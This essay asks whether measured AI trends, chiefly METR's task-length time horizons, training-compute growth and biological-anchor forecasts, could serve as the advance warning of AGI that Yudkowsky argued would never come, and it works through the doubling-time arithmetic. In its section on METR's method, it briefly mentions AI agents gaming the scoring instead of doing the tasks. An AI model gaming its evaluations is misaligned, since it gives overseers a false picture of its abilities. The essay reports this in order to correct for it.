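# Measured AI trends as a substitute for an AGI fire alarm

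## What a fire alarm does and why AGI was said to lack one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and when people should start preparing for it, for instance by working out how to keep such systems under control. One common view is that people should wait, because AGI is far off, nobody can usefully prepare for it yet, and some later event will make it clear when to start.

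In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in an essay titled "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" that no event short of AGI itself would ever signal to everyone at once that it is time to act. One reply is that people can rely on measured trends instead. Researchers can track AI progress, for example by the length of the tasks that AI systems complete or the amount of computing used to train them, then plot the measurements over time and extend the line. Whether such a trend can replace an alarm depends on what an alarm does.

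### Smoke and alarms

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm's main function is not to supply evidence of a fire, as most people would say, because smoke coming from under a door is better evidence. He could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was a real fire. Yet people who sit through smoke will leave when an alarm sounds. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire, and five of eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported it. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended to be calm.

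Yudkowsky argues that each person hides any worry, glances at the others, sees calm faces and takes the calm as evidence that there is no danger. People stay in their chairs because they fear looking foolish, but they tell themselves that they doubt there is a fire. They hesitate less at an alarm than at smoke, even though alarms go with fires less often, so doubt can't be what holds them back. Yudkowsky's answer is that an alarm makes it socially safe to leave by creating common knowledge, which means everyone knows that there may be a fire, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

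Many people can know something without it being common knowledge, because each may not know that the others know it. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) give the example of residents who each see vandalism in the courtyard through a crack in the drapes, unaware that the others have seen it too. This matters for some decisions that depend on what others will do. If two army divisions would win by attacking together but lose by attacking alone, it isn't enough for both generals to privately favor an attack. Each must also be confident that the other will attack, which depends on what the other believes about the first.

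Nobody can hold an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs in mind. De Freitas and colleagues propose that people instead treat an event that everyone visibly witnesses as known to all. In one of their studies, participants watched videos in which, for instance, two security guards saw a coffee spill, and then judged whether a belief with 18 layers of "he knows that she knows" was justified. When the guards had seen the spill in plain view of each other, 89.5% agreed that it was, compared with 17.5% when each had watched from hiding. The second figure should be zero, so people sometimes assume shared knowledge that does not exist. A real alarm does not need to produce certainty at every level either. *Beyond unison*, a 2026 paper on group music-making, explains that near-certainty at every level (everyone thinks it very likely, thinks it very likely that everyone thinks so, and so on) supports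 approximately the same behavior.

### What the essay denies

Yudkowsky accepts that there will be signs of approaching AGI, but he argues that every one will be open to dispute. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, he revised his views because the program seemed to rest on fairly general techniques. But anyone could look at the same result and conclude that Go was easier than people had thought. Similarly, some people once expected that a computer chess champion would require progress toward AGI, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that narrow methods were enough for chess. Yudkowsky sees a selection effect here. Nobody knows in advance how much thinking a task takes, so the impressive tasks that machines manage early will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

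Yudkowsky also expected each breakthrough to leave people roughly as uncertain as before, since they would still not know how many more AGI requires. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi said he was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky adds that progress depends on the people who know most, and that everyone further from the leading project will see even less. The anecdotes are hand-picked, and he concedes that people also said "decades away" when it was true, but he argues that the two situations felt the same to the people in them.

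One reader of the essay compared this with rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is twenty rolls before every roll, even the last, so a perfectly rational player gets no sign that the end is approaching. People who believe in measured trends have to reject this comparison, because they think progress toward AGI accumulates measurably and the expected wait shortens as it does.

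The essay's boldest claim is that no agreed sign of AGI will come 10, 5 or 2 years ahead. Prominent researchers had in effect published their own criteria for believing that AGI was near, and Yudkowsky thought these useless as warnings. They would believe it when they personally saw how to build AGI with current tools, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI impressed them as smart in ways that still seemed magical. The first would come very late for anyone outside the leading project. The second would never come, because people at the frontier always work on hard problems. The third more or less describes AGI itself.

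This argument reflects Yudkowsky's conclusion that most talk about AGI dates came from no model of progress at all. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was distant, he asked for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Those asked when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while those asked about every *task* gave a 50% chance within 44 years. The questionnaire may account for part of the gap, since the first group had already dated the automation of several particular occupations and may have felt bound to put "all occupations" later. Measured trends counter his complaint about missing models better than they counter the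 rest of his argument, because a fitted curve is a model, if a crude one, and anyone can check it against next year's data.

It is less effective against the thought experiment near the end of the essay. Yudkowsky imagines a person who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within N years and feels that this is too uncertain to act on. He then supposes that everyone else on Earth agrees with this estimate and believes it is right and proper to carry out some policy P at those odds. The date is no more certain than before. If acting on P now feels quite different, Yudkowsky argues, then uncertainty about the date was not the real reason for the person's hesitation.

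The experiment changes more than embarrassment. Some policies work only if others join in, and a company that stops training large models alone may fall behind. Universal agreement makes such a policy more likely to succeed as well as less embarrassing to support, so hesitating without it can be sensible. This makes the problem harder for a substitute alarm, because a better forecast can raise the estimated probability from 50% to 90% and leave everyone just as unsure what the others will do.

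### Are alarms really like that?

Katja Grace, who led the survey, doubts that even fire alarms fit Yudkowsky's description. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a person surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people waited through the alarm until someone in a vest told them to go. She suggests that alarms work in several ways. They wake people who are asleep. An institution may enforce evacuation. A person may have said beforehand that they would leave if the alarm went off, when saying so showed no fear. And because an alarm is impersonal, someone who gets up to check can point to it instead of staking their reputation on their sense of smell.

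Each of these routes can help a little without a single moment of universal agreement. Grace tentatively offers historical cases as examples. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong scientific support for the theory that certain chemicals were depleting the ozone layer, and several national bans seem to have followed, but small groups had been worried and investigating before then. She also observes that fire alarms are built by people, who designed the detector and the siren and taught one another what the noise means. *Security mindset fire alarms and trigger signatures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is likewise about which useful alarms people could build even if AGI doesn't come with any.

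Yudkowsky remains pessimistic about how people respond to warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his co-author Nate Soares note that COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research, although experts could not rule out a laboratory leak. As an example of a shock that did produce drastic action, they cite the September 11 attacks, after which the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and saw an opportunity. In their view, a warning triggers whatever response people have already prepared. Grace's built alarm and Yudkowsky's pessimism are compatible, since both make the result depend on work done beforehand.

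### Four tests for a substitute

A trend that is to replace the missing alarm therefore has to pass four tests:

1. It comes early enough for people to do something useful.
2. People read it the same way.
3. People know that others read it so.
4. An agreed response follows.

How early a warning must come depends on the response. A research program may need a decade, while an order to halt a training run may need far less. Smoke under a door fails as an alarm because people don't all interpret it the same way. The residents behind their drapes interpret the scene correctly and in the same way, but they fail because none of them knows about the others. The last requirement is agreement on P, which the thought experiment includes along with agreement on the odds.

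UNDRR's *Early warning system*, the definition that the UN's disaster-risk office uses, likewise makes timely action the purpose of the system. ESCAP's *Compendium of multi-hazard early warning cooperation* (2023), from the UN commission for Asia and the Pacific, lists four parts of such a system: knowledge of the risks, monitoring and forecasting, warnings from an official source, and the capacity to respond. AI trends belong mostly to monitoring and forecasting. The official source matters because it gives people a shared understanding of the danger, so villagers who hear a cyclone warning do not have to guess how their neighbors interpret the barometer.

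Other writers on AI risk ask for a more dramatic signal. In the EA Forum's terminology, a "warning shot" is an actual global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post, includes timeliness and an available policy response among its criteria, which match two of the tests. It also requires the event to be sudden, unexpected and visceral. A smooth trend is none of these, but it has the advantage of not requiring anyone to be hurt first.

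Defenders of measured trends may be making either of two claims. The weaker claim is that trends inform people who look at them, so someone who follows the data will have a better idea of when AGI might come than someone who waits for headlines. This only requires the trend to be early and roughly right. The stronger claim is that trends coordinate action, so that governments, companies and the public move together. This requires the trend to pass all four tests. Evidence for the weaker claim is not enough to establish the stronger one. *Beyond unison* draws on earlier work on public rituals to explain why: when people could settle on more than one course of action, common knowledge solves their coordination problem, but private information does not, however accurate it is. If the weaker claim is true, it refutes Yudkowsky's expectation that people will stay about equally uncertain until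 very near the end, but not his conclusion about alarms.

### Reading an exponential trend

Many AI trends rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI models. They test successive models on a benchmark, plot the results against release dates, fit a line, and extrapolate by extending it beyond the data. One much-discussed measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. As METR's Ajeya Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), it relies on rating tasks by how long a human expert would take to complete them.

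A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long it takes to double. If a quantity starts at level L and doubles every T months, its level after t months is L × 2^(t/T). A doubling time of seven months, METR's older estimate for the time horizon, means growth of about 3.3 times a year, the figure in *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on METR's revised numbers. Halve the doubling time to three and a half months and the yearly factor rises to nearly 11. Here is a made-up measure that starts at one hour:

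| Months elapsed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| 21 | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| 28 | 16 hours | 256 hours |

On an ordinary graph of exponential growth, the early values are too close to zero to tell apart and the late ones run off the top. Forecasters therefore usually plot such data on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 hours is as tall as the step from 8 to 16. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a doubling time of 3.5 months gives a line twice as steep as a doubling time of 7 months.

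The measure would need about 5.3 doublings to reach a 40-hour working week, which would take 37 months at the slower pace and 19 at the faster one. If a forecaster has the starting level wrong by a factor of two, the predicted date moves by one doubling time, or seven months at the slower pace. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the length of the whole wait, so the date is off by more months the further ahead the target lies.

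## The case for task length as an advance warning

The best-known curve in AI forecasting comes from METR, which plots the time horizons of leading AI models against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The best model's horizon grew from about two seconds in 2019 to about a working week by November 2026.

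No ordinary benchmark could track AI progress from 2017 to 2025. Models fail most of a new benchmark's tasks, improve for a while and then reach saturation, when they solve nearly all of them and the scores no longer separate strong models. To measure progress over a longer period, people had to compare the easy benchmarks of 2017 with the hard ones of 2025 and judge intuitively how much harder the later ones were. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein calls this comparison messy because people bring different assumptions to it. METR wanted a single measure for the whole period and chose the time people take to complete a task.

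### How METR measures a time horizon

The method starts with a collection of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six are single steps from a programmer's day that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to work out conversion rules from examples and write a script that uses them to convert data from one format to another. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scores every task, so nobody has to judge the answers.

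Each task has to be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish in an hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

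METR pays people with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. For the original study, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean would be two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Rein says METR chose the geometric mean so that a few very slow people would not dominate the estimate. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks and used their own estimates. They also left out failed attempts, which were almost half of all attempts on the longer tasks. Counting them would raise the horizons by 28–47%, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026).

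Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, questioned using time as a measure at all. He noted that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving an easy differential equation each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models could already answer olympiad math questions that defeat nearly everyone, but they still struggled with chores like booking a flight. Rein suggests that length is closer to the number of actions a task requires, and so to something like agency. He calls this speculative, but it is sensible to track for anyone worried about AI systems acting on their own.

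The third step is to give AI agents the same tasks. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and use tools. METR now runs each agent six times on every task, about a thousand runs in all. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring instead of doing the work. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

Models do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, and the fourth step turns this pattern into a number. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to its successes and failures:

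p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. We get h and β by fitting the formula to the runs. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, h and t affect p only through their ratio.

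Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope of this trend line gives the doubling time.

### What one horizon implies

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a convenient example from the middle of the curve. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon at about 25 minutes. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole fitted curve, and the algebra is easier with odds. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the formula above is the same as:

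odds = (h / t)^β

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so 4 = (137 / 25)^β and β ≈ 0.81. For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes and the odds of success are (137 / 480)^0.81, or about 0.36 to 1. That is a success rate of 0.36 / 1.36, or about 26%.

| Human time for the task | Implied success rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
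| 8 hours | 26% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of a little over two hours should already finish about a quarter of the tasks that take a person a full working day. Anyone waiting for AI to do a day's work reliably will therefore see it succeed some of the time well before then.

The 50% rate is an average across tasks near the horizon, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

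The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also gives advance warning. Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that if both horizons double at the same pace, then after a fixed delay models will succeed 80% of the time at tasks they complete half the time today. He put the delay at two doublings, which was 14 months at the rate of the time and would be shorter if the horizons doubled faster. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times as long as its 80% horizon, so its gap was nearer two and a half doublings.

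### The published doubling times

The first trend ran from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. That is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. In March 2025, METR announced a doubling time of about seven months. In the current version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues estimate 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The doubling time for the 80% horizon was almost the same, at 204 days.

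The researchers trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. If their tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler similarly found, in a November 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

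The doubling time for task length has shortened as newer models have been added. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision with more long tasks and a total of 228, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR's new estimates of the doubling time were 196.5 days since 2019 and 130.8 days since 2023.

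METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original. It also reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a figure from The Information that puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week.

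The long-run doubling time has hardly changed, while the recent one has fallen from about seven months to less than four. On a logarithmic axis, the line bends upward. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, dates the bend to 2024 and suggests that it was caused by reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about ten times a year in early 2026, equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

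The data support exponential growth so far but give little indication of where it will end. METR tested linear and hyperbolic fits on the data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fit much better than either. It rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no slowdown, but it also notes that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would give very different estimates of the ceiling.

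### From five hours to a month

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a horizon of about five hours. Reaching 167 hours, a working month, would take log₂(167 / 5), or about 5.1, doublings. A forecaster can estimate the wait by multiplying that number by the doubling time. A 40-hour week would take 3 doublings, and a 2,000-hour working year about 8.6.

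| Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for a week | Wait for a month | Wait for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 months | 33 months | 56 months |
| 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 13 months | 22 months | 37 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 11 months | 18 months | 31 months |

Month-long tasks would then arrive in August 2028 at the slowest of these rates, in September 2027 at the middle one, and around the end of May 2027 at the fastest. The date moves by fifteen months between the slowest and fastest rates, while a 2.3-fold error in Opus 4.5's horizon would move the middle date by only about five months.

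Kwa and colleagues had two reasons for choosing a month as the target. The first comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who proposed describing AI systems by how long human experts would need to match them. In his view, an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would exceed human performance at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The second reason is that new employees start producing value for their employer after roughly a month, so an AI with a horizon of that length might be able to learn the background to a job as a new employee does.

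The authors warn that their one-month horizon refers to software and research tasks, while Ngo's covers all tasks. They also note that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. No point on the curve therefore marks AGI, so someone has to decide which task length matters and why. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* offers one argument for choosing a year, which is that an AI with a year-long horizon might solve anything a human can in a field if people can split even the hardest problems there into pieces that would each take a person a year.

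In 2025 Kwa and colleagues gave mid-2029 as their central estimate for when AI would reach a one-month horizon, and said it might happen in 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster trend of 2024–2025 continued. If the doubling time as of November 2026 holds, it will happen in mid-2027. Someone who planned around the central estimate would then have two years less to prepare than they expected.

### Why a curve might warn better than an event

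The most important reason people give for favoring the task-length curve is that it provides dates in advance. They can name a level that worries them and estimate when models will reach it. By contrast, after an event like AlphaGo's victory, people know what a machine has just done, but they argue about what it means. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes METR's proposal as a way to foresee capabilities "we would strongly prefer to have advance warning about". The main example is AI that automates much of AI research, and METR suggested this might take a horizon of tens of hours.

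Large errors in the measured horizons would also move the forecast dates fairly little. Kwa and colleagues observe that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead, in under a decade, to agents that can do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings, so an error of that size would shift the dates by about 23 months at the original rate.

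This partly meets Yudkowsky's challenge to the conference panel to name the least impressive thing that AI would not do within two years. Someone who started from a five-hour horizon in November 2025 and extrapolated METR's trend would expect a horizon of 65 to 510 hours two years later, depending on the doubling time. They could then predict that by November 2027 no model would complete year-long software projects half the time. The range is wide and the prediction may be wrong, but it comes from a stated model, and anyone can check the result.

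Its defenders also like that it is measured in human working time. Ajeya Cotra calls this "the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive" in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and Ord describes it as a common currency for very different kinds of task. Policymakers know what a day's work is even if they have never heard of HCAST. A claim about 167-hour tasks is also harder to weaken by redefinition than a claim about AGI. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a panel in New York where a moderator asked who expected AGI by 2030, defined as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panelists did. Later, eight of the ten said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked some of them about this, they fell back on weaker definitions of AGI, and some said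 that it more or less existed already.

People still misread the units. METR (2026) lists the belief that a time horizon is how long an AI can work by itself. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do anyone's job for a day, because the people METR times come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire. When METR tried tasks from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An hour on METR's scale may therefore be only a few minutes for someone who knows the project. The curve makes people more likely to read the evidence in the same way, but some of them will share the same misreading.

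METR also publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can check the chart themselves. This matters because Yudkowsky thought that the people closest to the leading project would see the most and everyone else less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reproduced the plot from the public data before criticizing its statistics. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, made its own projections of when task length would reach a working day, week, month and year, and reran the fit 10,000 times with different selections of models to see how far the dates moved. It describes the results as an extrapolation if the trend continues, "not a forecast of product replacement".

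METR publishes time horizons only for models that are already public. It skips some releases and warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. People inside a company with a stronger unreleased model therefore still know about progress that METR's chart doesn't show.

Finally, each new model tests the trend, so errors in it can be corrected, whereas people can argue indefinitely about a single event. METR has changed its tasks and its analysis when it found faults. In late February 2026 it estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On March 3 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and two days later Cotra gave the figure as about 12 hours. Changes of this size matter little for the trend. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* tells policymakers not to worry about the difference between 12 and 16 hours, which is less than half a doubling, or about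 three months at the old rate. The same explainer forecast week-long tasks in 2028, month-long ones in 2029 and year-long ones in 2031. The first of these dates has already proved too late. Restarting the projection from week-long tasks puts month-long ones about two doublings away, or a little over seven months at the latest rate.

### Why software tasks might be enough

The chart covers mostly software, which is an obvious limitation because AGI means much more. Rein gives three reasons for the choice. Some of the dangers that METR worries about most depend on software, cybersecurity and AI research skills. AI companies concentrate on these areas, so progress tends to appear there first. These skills are also easier to measure, since a program can check whether code works but not whether a short story is good. Rein accepts that this focus could overstate what AI can do elsewhere. If the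 training methods are general, though, companies may be able to apply them to other work without much difficulty.

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* puts more weight on feedback. Much of AI research consists of writing software, so models that are good at it can help build their successors. Success on this narrow set of tasks would then come before faster progress everywhere. If so, measuring only these tasks is not a serious flaw in a warning, because people would want to know about that stage before AI can do everything else.

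Some evidence suggests that the trend isn't peculiar to METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, and again found exponential growth, doubling about every 70 days. They think that figure is too short, because the benchmark's time estimates probably understate how long the easiest repairs take. They also rated their own tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as changing conditions or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. In later work, METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the time horizons differed widely, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A forecast of when AI will complete month-long software tasks is therefore a poor guide to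 when it will do a month's worth of some other job, even if it will eventually do both.

The researchers also read transcripts of failed runs to see what had improved. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 failures by o1, a reasoning model from 2024. This improvement counts against the suspicion that models had only memorized more answers, because recovering from mistakes is useful in almost any long task.

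### Cotra's early warning system

Cotra is associated with the idea that METR's work can serve as an early warning system. The phrase goes back to the same 80,000 Hours interview, which Rob Wiblin recorded with her on October 20, 2025, before she joined METR, when she was a senior advisor at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The summary that Wiblin published with the episode uses the phrase for something society still lacks, saying that she "believes society needs better early warning systems". It also lists transparency requirements for AI companies and a plan for turning AI labor toward the problems that AI creates.

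In the conversation, Wiblin asked how people might get more warning of AI's effects. Some informed people expect AI to raise economic growth by a fraction of a percentage point, others expect growth of 1,000% a year, and talking to each other has not resolved the disagreement. Cotra thinks each camp has a ready explanation for the other's error. The skeptics have heard too many predictions of sudden change, and the others think skeptics always assume some bottleneck.

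Cotra's first suggestion was to measure whether and how AI is speeding up software development and AI research. She wanted to check benchmark results against evidence from real work, such as another METR study, a randomized trial in which software developers completed items from their own to-do lists with or without AI. The developers were slower with AI. Cotra did not expect this to last, but she was glad that someone had begun to collect the data. METR published the trial in July 2025, when its chart already included models that succeeded about half the time on tasks of well over an hour.

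## Compute, training loss and benchmark scores as advance warning

METR can measure a model's time horizon only once the model exists. People who want earlier notice can watch training compute and pretraining loss, though neither measures what a model can do. Developers have to build data centers before they can train models in them, and they can check how well a model predicts text before they train it to do useful work.

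### Compute and data centers

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. At the fivefold rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

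This growth is visible in advance because it depends on data centers. One that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, and its owner needs land, permits and a grid connection, which are hard to hide. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

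That is enough for a rough estimate of what someone could train there. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If Meta used the whole site for three months, or 7.8 million seconds, and got 40% of the chips' full speed, the run would come to

3.7 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

or about 23 times as much as Grok 4. Anyone can do this calculation in 2026 for a model that might appear in 2028. But if the largest run kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release, it would reach about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by spring 2028. Even the biggest planned site would not be enough for that in three months, so developers would need longer runs or several sites at once.

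Compute data can also warn of a slowdown. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense. Developers should reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would drop from five times a year to about 3.6. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI notes that this cannot continue for many years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year.

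### What more compute buys

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power law in compute, a result that the podcast CoRecursive uses to explain why spending more on chips "just worked". In symbols:

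L = (C₀ / C)^α

The loss L follows L = (C₀/C)^α, where C is the compute, C₀ is a constant, and α was about 0.05 in the 2020 paper. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. If the loss starts at 1.00 and compute grows fivefold a year, the loss will be 0.92 after one year, 0.85 after two and 0.79 after three, falling a little less each year. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute, which would take 8.6 years at this pace.

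Developers can fit the scaling law to small, cheap runs and predict the loss of a large run before paying for it. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But no one can tell from a loss of 0.79 whether a model can write software or run a laboratory. To estimate a date for AGI from compute, a forecaster needs a separate estimate of how much compute is enough.

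### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to make that estimate in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

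To estimate the compute required, Cotra used several reference points from biology. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years or so, which is one guess at the computation needed to learn to be an adult. A far higher guess is the computation that all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Other reference points lie between these two, and most of them start from a neural network of roughly the brain's size but differ in how much training it needs. Cotra weighted the reference points to produce a probability distribution. She then projected cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

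Exponential growth makes this approach less hopeless than the range of anchors suggests. The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, but at today's growth rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, compute would cross the whole range in about 24 years. The approach still requires growth to last that long and the anchors to be relevant.

In December 2021 Yudkowsky published "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", a reply to forecasts that estimate AGI's computing needs from the brain's. His main argument is that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The requirement depends on the method, and methods change. If AGI arrived in 2040, he thought, its developers would use a method that nobody knew in 2020, so the computation that 2020 methods would need was irrelevant. As a precedent, he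 cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared computers with brains and forecast human-level AI by about 2010.

In the dialogue, a defender falls back on the weaker claim that the calculation gives at least a soft upper bound, since nobody will need more compute than the known method does. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the known method works at all. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. AI models have since gone well past that level, but developers also changed the training methods, so this is not a clean test of his suspicion.

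Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the upper bound later that month. Karnofsky thought the report was useful, even though it could not pinpoint a year, because it suggested that compute on the scale of the anchors would probably become affordable this century. That made transformative AI likely this century, and possibly much sooner if someone found a better method. Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in February 2022 and added that human inventions usually end up within a few orders of magnitude of their natural counterparts in efficiency. Alexander concluded that the anchors deserved some weight, though not necessarily much. Cotra moved the median to about 2040 that August.

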